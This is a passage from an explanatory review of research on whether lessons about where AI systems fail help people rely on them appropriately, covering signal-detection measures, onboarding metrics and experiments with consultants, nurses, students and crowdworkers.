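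With so few receipts, one decision can change these values a lot, and a rate of 0% or 100% would make them infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This correction would lower the bookkeeper's *d*′ to 0.31.

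Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People in these datasets were about as poor as the fictitious bookkeeper at telling good advice from bad, but they leaned towards rejecting advice.

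Suppose a general warning that AI can be wrong gave the bookkeeper the same habits as these people. She would accept 20% of wrong proposals, down from 60%, so an experimenter who tracked only overreliance would report that it had fallen by two thirds. But she would also accept only 34% of the correct proposals that could fix her errors, down from 75%. Her sensitivity, *d*′, would hardly change. Knowing a failure region should raise *d*′, because it gives the user a reason to treat some proposals differently.

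Sometimes, however, accepting more advice would help people more than greater sensitivity would. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more of the AI's advice would have helped these people greatly.

The same formulas can measure knowledge and reliance on one scale. On the nine receipts where the bookkeeper and the software first disagreed, she expected the software to be right on three of the four it got right and on one of the five it got wrong. Her predictions have a *d*′ of 1.52, while her decisions on the same receipts have a *d*′ of 0.42. The difference directly measures how much of her knowledge she does not use in her decisions.

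### Measures proposed for onboarding

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measures for onboarding that developers could calculate from logs of people's decisions. The measures cover the quality of the final decisions, how people used the AI, what harm followed, and what people learned over time. Lee reports no experiment with them and calls the list a starting point.

*Changed-to-wrong* is the share of all decisions in which a person gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. The bookkeeper does this on 3 of 20 receipts (15%). *Regret* is the share of final answers that are wrong although either the person or the software had the right one, and hers is 4 in 20 (20%). *Accept-on-wrong* is the share of the software's wrong proposals that match the person's final answer, and hers is 5 in 7 (71%).

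Lee also proposes a *reliance slope*, which is how much more often a person's final answer matches the AI's when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The bookkeeper's final answers match 12 of 13 correct proposals and 5 of 7 wrong ones, for a slope of 21 percentage points. Lee takes a higher slope to mean better calibration, but the slope also partly measures the person's own skill at the task. If the bookkeeper had never looked at the software's proposals, her first answers would have been final, matching 9 of the 13 correct proposals and 2 of the 7 wrong ones, for a slope of 41 points. RAIR and RSR avoid this problem because they are calculated only from disagreements.

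None of these measures fits a chatbot conversation very well, because there may be no first answer to record and the output may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output and watching what people do with them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with the help of GPT-4. The researchers scored overreliance by how much the planted misinformation affected each person's final work, and also logged clicks, scrolling and copying.

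People who overrelied tended to copy whole sections, while the others made finer edits after pasting. Some people hesitated over a false answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the answer anyway. A score based only on the final work would not distinguish them from people who never doubted the answer, although the two groups may need different help. The participants had no lessons about where the chatbot failed, so the experiment shows how to measure overreliance in a conversation, but not whether knowledge reduces it.

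### Testing whether people can predict failures

Stringham and colleagues considered three possible reasons why the 2023 lessons had not improved exam scores: the AI's errors might follow no pattern worth teaching, the algorithm might have described the patterns badly, or team accuracy might have been the wrong measure.

They used coverage and the error ratio to reject the first explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 in all five mathematics subjects examined. Two health subjects also reached this threshold and accounted for 36.7% of the errors on health questions. So there were failure regions to teach, although "mathematics" would have described most of them as well as any finer pattern.

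To test the second explanation, the researchers ran several automatic methods on the questions that a model had got wrong and compared the resulting descriptions with the failure patterns they already knew about. Another model, o3-mini, rated each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and the researchers averaged the best rating for each known pattern. They checked o3-mini's ratings for one method against a person's and found close agreement.

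The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what the questions had in common. Stringham and colleagues summarise its score as close to 4, meaning that a description captures the main idea but may miss details. Its scores ranged from 2.17 to 4.47, depending on the model, the questions and whether GPT-4o was also given the model's reasoning. The 2023 algorithm never scored above 3.25. On the exam questions without the model's reasoning, the simplest method scored 4.47 for mathematics and 3.50 for health, while the 2023 algorithm scored 2.40 and 2.67. A score of 3 often means that a description leaves out something essential, so people may have received lessons that were too vague to use.

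The comparison has some limits. Stringham and colleagues adapted the 2023 algorithm to look only for the AI's errors, which was not its original purpose. The ratings cover only how well a method recovers known patterns, not everything else it produces.

For the third explanation, 20 people looked at 20 exam questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were unsure. They did not have to answer the questions. They then had lessons based on the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same 20 questions again in random order. Five of the questions matched none of the descriptions.

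After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people predicted the AI's failures more accurately. The improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009; effect size, Cohen's *d* = 0.88). Accuracy rose by an average of 20 percentage points among people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points among those with one. Some people still predicted poorly, with accuracy as low as 25%.

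Stringham and colleagues call the effect size of 0.88 large. The published figures are consistent with dividing the average improvement by the spread of individual improvements, since 0.88 × √20 is about 3.9, and a *t*-value of that size gives the reported *p*-value. An effect size calculated this way is large when most people improve by similar amounts. It is not directly comparable with the usual benchmark of 0.8 for a large effect, which is based on the spread of people's scores.

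The experiment had no control group. People may predict differently the second time because they have already thought about the questions or worked out what the researchers hope to see. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited through their own network. The researchers had first tried crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they believed only two of six had understood the task. Prediction tests may therefore be difficult to use with the kind of people who took part in the earlier experiments.

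Some of the reported gain may reflect familiarity with the lessons instead of a better idea of when the AI would fail. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and people got these right if they recognised that no description applied. They could hardly have done so before seeing any descriptions, and their accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If these questions counted towards the overall score, they alone would have raised it by about 16 points (5/20 × 63), roughly as much as the whole reported improvement.

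The researchers offer noise in the descriptions as one reason why the 2023 exam scores stayed flat. If the gain is real, noise cannot be the whole reason, because they taught the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. But the paper's account of the test screen indicates that the researchers judged people's choices "based on the onboarding". To the extent that they did, people could score well by accurately learning a bad description.

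The experiment also did not measure reliance. Participants stated whether they would use the AI, but they were never shown an answer from it to accept or reject. The better predictions in 2025 and the unchanged exam scores in 2023 came from different people, so comparing them cannot show that anyone knew where the AI would fail and followed it anyway.

### How much an unchanged average can hide

The 2023 exam experiment also gives good evidence against an average gain of more than about 4 points from the lessons, but not against a smaller one. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower with lessons than without them. Mozannar and colleagues do not report a confidence interval for this difference, but their published standard errors give a 95% interval of about −5.3 to +4.1 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, close to the 2.2 points that chance alone would produce with 50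 people per group answering 15 questions each.

A gain that occurs only inside a failure region shrinks when researchers average it over all cases. If the region contains 20% of the cases, a 10-point gain there raises overall accuracy by only 2 points. The table below shows how often an experiment as precise as the 2023 one would find a statistically significant difference.

| Gain inside a region with 20% of cases | Gain in overall accuracy | Chance of a significant result |
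|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 7% |
| 10 points | 2 points | 13% |
| 20 points | 4 points | 38% |
| 30 points | 6 points | 71% |

The bookkeeper from the first example gains 30 points on mixed receipts if she recognises all of them and never doubts an ordinary one. Even then, the experiment would fail to detect the benefit about three times in ten. Researchers would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain in overall accuracy.

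The dilution was probably smaller for the exam questions. If the test drew equally on all 14 subjects, about 36% of its questions came from the five subjects on which GPT-3.5-turbo was weak. The confidence interval would then still be consistent with a gain of about 11 points on those questions, provided nothing changed on the others.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by testing more cases from the region and scoring them separately. If 50 people per group each answered 15 questions from the region, a 10-point gain on those questions would be three to four times its standard error, and the experiment would almost always detect it.

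### An experiment that would measure the gap

None of the experiments described so far measured people's knowledge, recognition of cases and reliance together. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to lessons about the AI's failure region or to equally long lessons about the task that don't mention the region. Everyone would then work through new cases, half of them from inside the region. For each case, they would record a first answer, see the AI's answer and give a final one, without learning whether they were right.

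To calculate both RAIR and RSR for each set of cases, the researchers would need the AI to be right on some cases inside the region and wrong on some outside it. People's first answers would show how good they are at the task in each set. Asking for these answers may change how people use the AI, so another group could skip this step.

Afterwards, people who had the lessons about the region would sort new cases by whether they belong to it, without seeing the AI's answers. This would give the recognition rate, *r*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*. Finally, they would describe the region in their own words. These two tests have to come last because asking about the region earlier would remind people of the lessons just before they decide whether to follow the AI.

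The combination of results would show where the expected argument breaks down:

| Result after the lessons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People cannot describe the region | They did not learn it |
| They can describe it, but *r* is low | They do not recognise its cases |
| They recognise its cases, but follow the AI on them as often as the control group | They do not act on what they know |
| They follow the AI less on all cases, and *d*′ does not rise | Their doubt has spread beyond the region |
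| They follow the AI less only inside the region, but are no more accurate there | Their own answers are no better than the AI's |

People may fit more than one row, and an average could combine someone who never learned the region where the AI fails with someone who learned it and ignored it. The researchers would need to compare each person's results across the tests, with enough cases per person to give stable rates. Lee also recommends checking whether what people learn lasts and carries over to new versions of the AI. A second session with an updated model could show whether people keep avoiding a region after the AI has stopped failing there.

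## Failing to recognise that a case lies in the failure region

A bookkeeper who has learned that the software is often wrong on mixed receipts still has to notice when a receipt is mixed. Examples in a lesson are usually labelled by type, but the receipts she handles at work are not, and nobody asks her whether each one is mixed.

Recognising a case in the failure region requires three things. First, the feature that marks the region must be visible, but the printer paper may appear on the receipt only as a product code. Second, she must look for it by reading the lines and not just the total. Third, she must judge whether what she sees fits the description. A receipt with printer paper and groceries is clearly mixed, but she may hesitate over one with a box of envelopes and a single chocolate bar.

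Suppose she succeeds at each step on 80% of the mixed receipts that reach it. Her recognition rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. If she never mistakes an ordinary receipt for a mixed one, the earlier formula gives a team accuracy of 0.84 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 87%, which is half of the six-point gain that her knowledge could bring. Of 200 mixed receipts, she misses about 100. She gets 40 of those right by following the software, but would have got 70 right by deciding for herself. Unless someone later corrects her books, she won't learn of the loss, because the mixed receipts she misses look ordinary to her.

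### Marks that anyone can see and marks that take skill

Some descriptions are much easier to apply than others. One flagged group in the hotel-review experiment was "reviews under 50 words", which anyone can recognise, even someone who is very bad at spotting fakes. "Problems with a hidden trap" is harder to apply because finding the trap requires solving most of the problem. Readers who fall into the trap don't see it, so the people who most need the warning are the least able to use it.

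Stringham and colleagues give examples of both sorts. When they asked GPT-4o what a model's wrong answers had in common, their prompt included three sample descriptions: questions that require adding two-digit numbers, questions that contain negation words, and questions that involve computing an integral as an intermediate step. A user can spot negation words by reading the question, but she has to know the steps of the solution to tell that one of them is an integral. The researchers told GPT-4o to avoid vague words such as "complex", but they did not ask for features that a user could see before solving the problem.

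The resulting descriptions varied in the same way. For the school skill of multiplying and dividing with fractions, one description was "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division", which is easy to check. Another was about word problems that require "careful interpretation", which a careless reader will not notice is needed. The first scored higher (4 against 3), but the scores measured only how closely a description matched the known failure pattern, not how easy it was to use.

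Coverage and the error ratio also do not account for whether a user can recognise that a case has the pattern. Their formal definitions use a function that returns "true" for every case that has the pattern, so they assume the cases have already been sorted without error, whereas a user has to sort them herself.

The red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers in the experiment with behavior descriptions are an intermediate case. Without the on-screen notice, a user would have to recognise that a bird is one of these two species, which is still easier than telling which one it is. A description is most useful when it takes less skill to recognise that a case is in the failure region than to solve it.

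Developers can't always choose the easier mark, though, because it may not match the AI's errors well. The bookkeeper could spot a supermarket receipt faster than a mixed one. But if she went by that mark, she would doubt the software on a supermarket receipt that lists only printer paper, and trust it on a petrol station receipt that lists fuel for the van and a birthday card.

### Matching a case to the wrong description

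The clearest evidence of trouble at the third step comes from the test in which Stringham and colleagues had people predict GPT-3.5-turbo's failures before and after lessons. Predictions improved on average, but the results varied widely by subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
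| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Logical fallacies | 36% | 64% |
| High school psychology | 47% | 73% |
| Public relations | 24% | 47% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| Business ethics | 67% | 83% |
| High school government and politics | 50% | 63% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
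| Questions that matched no description | 0% | 63% |

Stringham and colleagues count ten subjects on which predictions improved, but one of these is the group of questions that matched no description. Among the actual subjects, predictions improved on nine, worsened on four and stayed the same on one.

The descriptions in the lessons explicitly mentioned eight of the nine subjects that improved, all except business ethics, and none of the four that got worse. People therefore did better when the description named the subject of a question than when they had to judge for themselves whether a description applied.

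Moral scenarios show how that judgement can go wrong. One description told participants that the AI tends to succeed on questions related to sociology. A question about whether someone behaved badly can look like sociology to someone who has just read that. Before the lessons, participants made 16 predictions that the AI would fail on a moral question. Afterwards they made 3. Both figures fit a total of 25 predictions (16/25 is 64% and 3/25 is 12%), so accuracy apparently fell because people stopped expecting failures they had previously expected.

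The opposite happened with statistics. Participants had learned that the AI was likely to fail on mathematics with quantitative calculations, and they seem to have counted statistics as part of it. Their predictions of success fell from 16 to 10, and accuracy fell too. The same happened with machine learning. For the bookkeeper, the mistake about moral scenarios would lower *r* and the mistake about statistics would raise *f*. The same set of lessons seems to have produced both mistakes.

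This explanation is plausible but came after the results. Participants also wrote down their reasons for each choice, which could show directly which description they had in mind, but the published analysis by subject relies on the counts of predictions, which are small. The drop in anatomy, which the researchers don't specifically explain, could be due to two or three people. The earlier doubt about how the researchers scored the predictions matters less here, because the issue is how participants matched questions to descriptions.

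People seem to have had the same difficulty with questions that matched no description. Some of those who missed this may have used a description that didn't fit, and others may have relied on their own opinion of the AI.

Such mistakes quickly cancel out the benefit of the cases that people do recognise. If the bookkeeper had the same rates as the Wikipedia participants who had written accurate rules (*r* ≈ 0.53 and *f* ≈ 0.39), she would score 79%, five points less than if she had never heard of mixed receipts. Some of those participants' errors, however, may not have been failures of recognition.

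### Having a rule and thinking of it

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran experiments that showed a gap between having knowledge and using it. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. About 10% of students found it without help. Others first read a story about a general who takes a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About 30% of these students found the solution by themselves, and about 75% did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

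A large share of the students had the knowledge they needed but did not use it until someone told them it was relevant. An on-screen notice that a case lies in a known failure region would help the bookkeeper as the hint helped the students. But a fortress looks nothing like a tumour, whereas a mixed receipt shows the feature that the rule mentions. The comparison fits best when a description names something abstract, such as a hidden trap, and people learned it from examples that look different from the present case.

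Research on *prospective memory*, which means remembering to do something when the occasion arises, fits the bookkeeper's situation more closely. She intends to be careful with mixed receipts, but she is busy entering dates and amounts when one turns up. In a typical experiment, people work on a task with words and must also press a key whenever a certain target appears. Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues found in 2005 that people remembered to press the key more often when the target was a whole word than when it was a syllable inside one. The task already required them to read whole words, so they came across the target without searching for it. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper should more easily remember a rule about the shop's name, which she has to enter anyway, than one about individual items, which she would otherwise skip.

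Forgetting a rule cannot explain everything, however, since the participants in the Wikipedia experiment made their mistakes with the rules on the screen.

### Consultants who had heard a warning

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which in 2023 tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on tasks close to their own work. The "frontier" separates tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it makes them do worse. It is "jagged" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides.

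The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a task designed to be beyond what GPT-4 could do at the time without a good deal of guidance. The consultants had to tell the head of a fictitious company which of its three brands to invest in for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet appeared complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. Someone who pasted the whole exercise into GPT-4 would get the wrong brand.

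The researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after some training. The journal article describes this training as an overview of prompt engineering, with videos and documents on how to use the tool well. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), adds that in a session of about 30 minutes, the trainers explained the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, showed an example of its reasoning going wrong, and cautioned the consultants against relying on it heavily for such tasks. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on a similar problem they had just solved without it.

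| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 after training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The trained group had been told that AI fails at "problem solving", not only that it can be wrong. That failure region is very broad, but the warning came just before a problem-solving task. The group still chose the right brand least often.

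Candelon and colleagues write that trained consultants did "considerably worse" than those who used GPT-4 without training, but the evidence for harm is weaker than this wording suggests. The difference of 10.6 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the published figures give a 95% interval from about 22 points worse to about 1 point better. That interval is still strong evidence against the expected result, that the warning would clearly improve the consultants' answers.

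It is less clear that the consultants failed to recognise the case. They hardly needed to work out that GPT-4 might err on the task, because the trainers had linked their warning to it. But the warning was about problem solving in general and did not identify which part of the problem GPT-4 would get wrong. To find that part, the consultants had to notice that the interviews undermined the spreadsheet. This takes skill, which most of them had, since five in six of those without AI found the right answer. Even so, a consultant who begins with GPT-4's recommendation and a neat argument for it may never go back to the interviews with an open mind.

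The quality of GPT-4's arguments would have made the error harder to see for a consultant who expected a wrong answer to be badly argued. Many participants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated recommendations made with GPT-4 as more coherent than those made without it, even among wrong recommendations.

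Candelon and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The training taught people to get more out of the tool and also warned them about it. On a separate set of product development tasks, which GPT-4 handled well, consultants with an overview produced slightly better work than those who had GPT-4 alone (5.86 against 5.68 out of 10). On the brand task, trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner than untrained ones with the same tool. Both results would make sense if the training had made people rely more on GPT-4 in general. No group received the warning without the lessons in prompting, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

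A better test would be to ask the consultants, before they saw GPT-4's answer, whether the brand question was one of the tasks they had been warned about. If they said yes and still adopted the wrong answer, they would have recognised the risk but failed to act on it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the location of the frontier was not obvious to the consultants, but the trained group had been told roughly where to expect it.

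### Nurses who did not see which predictions were wrong

People who have no description of a failure region can fail to recognise an error from the case itself, even if they know their job well. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which this happened. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did so without AI, with an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both.

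Participants scored higher when they showed more concern for patients who had an emergency and less for the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% makes sense if the score was the difference in concern between the two groups of patients. It would mean that participants were more worried about the patients in less danger. Morey and colleagues report that misleading predictions did lead nurses to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

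Nurses without the AI easily handled cases that it struggled with, so the necessary information and skill were available. But further analysis suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, and do not attribute the result to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI. Adding annotations that highlighted vital signs made no significant difference, so they did not stop misleading percentages from influencing people, although the AI had also chosen what to highlight.

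Morey and colleagues do not mention telling participants which kinds of patient the AI tended to misjudge, so their results are evidence about people who have to find the errors unaided. A good description of the errors might have helped, but participants would still have had to recognise which patients it applied to. An imagined night shift in the article illustrates this difficulty. A dashboard marks a patient as low risk because the AI has missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours, and the nurse moves on. Even if she had known that the AI overlooks slow rises, she would have had to check several hours of readings to see one, and the low-risk rating was a reason not to check.

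## Losing trust in the AI as a whole after learning of specific errors

A bookkeeper who can tell mixed receipts from ordinary ones may still come to trust the software less on both. She knows that a petrol station receipt for fuel alone is ordinary, but she has just read that the software makes mistakes, so she works out the deduction herself. This is *overgeneralisation*, in which a warning about one region lowers reliance on the AI outside it. She classified the receipt correctly but treated it as if it were mixed, so it counts towards the false-alarm rate, *f*.

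A little overgeneralisation can cancel the benefit of a warning. Suppose she recognises half of the mixed receipts (*r* = 0.5). If she also overrides the software on 10% of the ordinary ones, her team accuracy is 0.84 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 85%, one point better than if she always followed it. If she overrides it on 20% of them, her accuracy is 83%, one point worse. In 1,000 receipts, the second case means overriding the software on 80 more ordinary receipts than the first.

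### When doubt ought to spread

An error on one kind of task is sometimes good evidence about how the AI will do on others. If the software gets mixed receipts wrong because it misreads small print, it will probably misread faded receipts too, and the bookkeeper is right to watch out for those. So losing trust in the AI outside the failure region can be *justified updating*.

Even then, lower trust need not change what she does. Suppose she starts out thinking the software has a 10% chance of being badly made, which would make it right on only 60% of ordinary receipts instead of 95%. She therefore expects it to get 91.5% of them right. The news about mixed receipts raises that chance to 30%, and she now expects 84.5%. Her trust has fallen for a good reason, but she gets only 70% right by herself, so she should still follow the software on ordinary receipts. Overriding it there would make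 sense only if she thought it was more than 71% likely to be badly made.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) uses a stricter standard from decision theory, called *choice independence*. Someone who would give task A to an AI that is good at both A and B should also give task A to an AI that is good at A but bad at B. This standard applies only if performance on B gives no information about performance on A. For example, a doctor who finds an AI reliable on flu and allergies should keep using it for those after learning that it does badly on rare conditions.

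An experimenter could separate overgeneralisation from justified updating by telling all participants how accurate the AI is outside the failure region, but warning only half of them about the region itself. The warning would then tell participants nothing new about the AI's accuracy on other cases. If the warned participants believed the accuracy figure but still relied on the AI less in those cases than the unwarned participants did, they would be overgeneralising.

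### Errors on one crop and doubts about another

Erlei and colleagues tested choice independence with 611 people online. Each participant played a farmer who predicted how much water two invented crops needed, using three numbers about the environment. For the easy crop, participants received a rule of thumb that made them fairly accurate. They did worse on the hard crop, where they had to find a rule from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. Depending on the condition, the AI gave the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

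When the AI erred on the hard crop, people handed over fewer predictions to the AI for the easy crop, although it was as good at those as before. This looks like overgeneralisation. But errors on the easy crop could make people hand over more predictions for the hard one.

Justified updating might explain the first result. The less someone has seen of the AI's work on the easy crop, the more reasonable it is to take errors on the hard crop as a sign of poor quality. It explains the second result less well, because failing at an easy task is hardly a sign of being good at a hard one. Perhaps people saw an AI that erred only on the easy crop as a specialist in the work they needed help with. Whatever the reason, how errors on one task affected trust in the AI on the other depended on which of the two tasks people felt able to do themselves.

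People also reacted differently to the AI's errors on the easy crop than to its errors on the hard one. On the easy crop, the people who delegated less were those who predicted better than the faulty AI, which was sensible. On the hard crop, everyone delegated less, including people who predicted worse than the AI.

### Exercises that exposed an AI's mistakes

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people to judge an AI's advice critically by having them look for its mistakes. They asked 234 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review in two batches of ten, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and the ten words that had most influenced it, and then answered again. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch, but nobody told the participants this.

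Between the batches, about three-quarters of the participants did eight exercises. They could correct the AI's highlighting of words, and they said whether its answer was right. Then they learned whether the answer was right and which highlights they should have changed. The other participants, the control group, classified the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Measure | Before the exercises | After | Significant change? |
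|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% | Yes |
| Switches to the AI's answer when they first disagreed | 34% | 28% | No |
| Correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 38% | 30% | No |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% | No |

The fall in RAIR narrowly missed statistical significance. The published *p*-values seem to come from one-sided tests for an improvement, so the 0.981 reported for RAIR corresponds to about 0.019 for a fall. The researchers had set the threshold at 0.017 because they were testing several hypotheses.

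At face value, these people relied on the AI less well after the exercises. General scepticism should at least have raised RSR, but they adopted less of the correct advice and were no better at resisting the wrong advice. Their average rates give a sensitivity, *d*′, of about 0.05 before the exercises and −0.25 after them, so they could not tell good advice from bad at either point. These values are rough because each batch contained only two wrong pieces of advice.

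However, the exercises may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared each group's change between the batches, they found no significant difference between the people who had done the exercises and the control group. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so people in both groups may have done worse because they were tired.

He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression made people rely on the AI less. In the group that saw the AI's worst performances first, RAIR fell from 43% to 29%. But the order of the exercises made no significant difference. After the exercises, 14 of the 60 people who saw the good examples first matched or beat the AI's accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw the bad ones first and 11 of the 57 in the control group. The researchers see partial support for an effect of order in these counts, although gaps this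 size could easily be chance.

Relying less on the AI may also have been reasonable. The AI was wrong in four of the eight exercises, two and a half times its error rate in the batches, and participants got no other feedback. Anyone who took the exercises as typical would have concluded that the AI was right half of the time, and would have had good reason to rely on it less.

Participants' own estimates don't fit this explanation well. People who did the exercises thought the AI had been right on about 6.0 of the ten reviews in the first batch and 5.9 in the second, so they had underrated it before they saw any confirmed mistakes. Their scores on a trust questionnaire also fell only slightly, and not significantly. Their reliance could still have changed, since trust guides reliance without completely determining it, according to *Trust in automation*.

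Participants learned from the exercises that the AI's answers and highlights could be wrong, but not on which kinds of review. A developer who teaches with examples of failure can avoid part of this problem by saying how common the failures are and where they occur.

### Warnings that name no region

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students either to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

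The lesson seems to have made students distrust the AI in general without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They may have rejected the answers that looked odd to them, and on a hard puzzle the right answer can look as odd as a wrong one.

Longer teaching that includes practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that improved how middle-school students managed their use of a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper recommends teaching practical skills, such as questioning an unsatisfactory answer, along with facts about how AI works. The students were younger than Puppart and Aru's and did a different task, so the longer lesson is only one possible reason for the better result.

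Telling people to be suspicious does not seem to be enough either. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports on experiments by its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse during the session. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for general warnings. In three experiments, participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The correct diagnosis depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on all ten pictures with one mix of colours (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment, the reverse in the others) and right on the other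 50. None of the warnings mentioned that the errors were confined to this mix.

| Experiment and warning | Errors in the failure region, with warning | Errors there, without warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3: the same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

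In the first experiment, only the statement about the 20% that were wrong made a significant difference, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The general warning had a significant effect in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with new participants, it had no significant effect while the AI was giving advice. People in the third experiment who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of the same pictures. So even with a warning, the AI's advice caused many mistakes that people would not have made alone.

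In the first experiment, people with and without a warning made about equally few errors outside the failure region. But the task was too easy to show whether a general warning makes people careful only where the AI is wrong or also reduces their reliance on it elsewhere. People without an AI got almost all of the pictures right, so a participant who had stopped relying on the AI altogether would have made few additional errors. Likewise, if the bookkeeper were as good as the software on ordinary receipts, her false alarms would not lower her score, so nobody could detect them from it.

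Results from the first experiment hint that doubt did spread. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. When participants estimated this rate afterwards, those given no information about its accuracy guessed 22%, those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong guessed 27%, and those who had read that 80% were correct guessed 35%. The group given no information made the most accurate estimate but also followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

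Vicente and Matute also cite two findings that suggest a general loss of trust. Kim and Song found that people who were told an AI was right 80% of the time, or wrong 20% of the time, trusted it less and accepted less of its advice than people who were told nothing about its performance. Gaba and colleagues found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### How heavily people count an AI's mistakes

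In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than the human alternative. People also judge the algorithm more harshly than they would a person who made similar mistakes. Erlei and colleagues note that researchers have replicated this in many settings, but that people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks they regard as objective.

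Algorithm aversion is a judgement about the tool as a whole, and people can reach it by overgeneralising from one weak spot. There is some logic in judging machines more harshly than people, because software tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas a person who gets a mixed receipt wrong may have been tired and may get the next one right. But this is a reason to expect more errors on mixed receipts, and gives little reason to expect them on fuel receipts.

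In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, average bids for an AI tool fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as people saw it fail on one, three or five diagrams out of ten. A successful diagram paid 50 cents, so if the tool succeeds as often on new diagrams as on the ten people saw, the chance to use it is worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. By this rough estimate, people did not overreact to the errors, since their bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20.

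People therefore reacted less to additional errors than the errors warranted, but they bid far too little after only one error. They may have bid low for reasons unrelated to the tool's mistakes. They had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and some people dislike gambling. The fall in bids as errors increased is also weak evidence of aversion, because a tool that fails on half of its diagrams is worth less than one that fails on a tenth.

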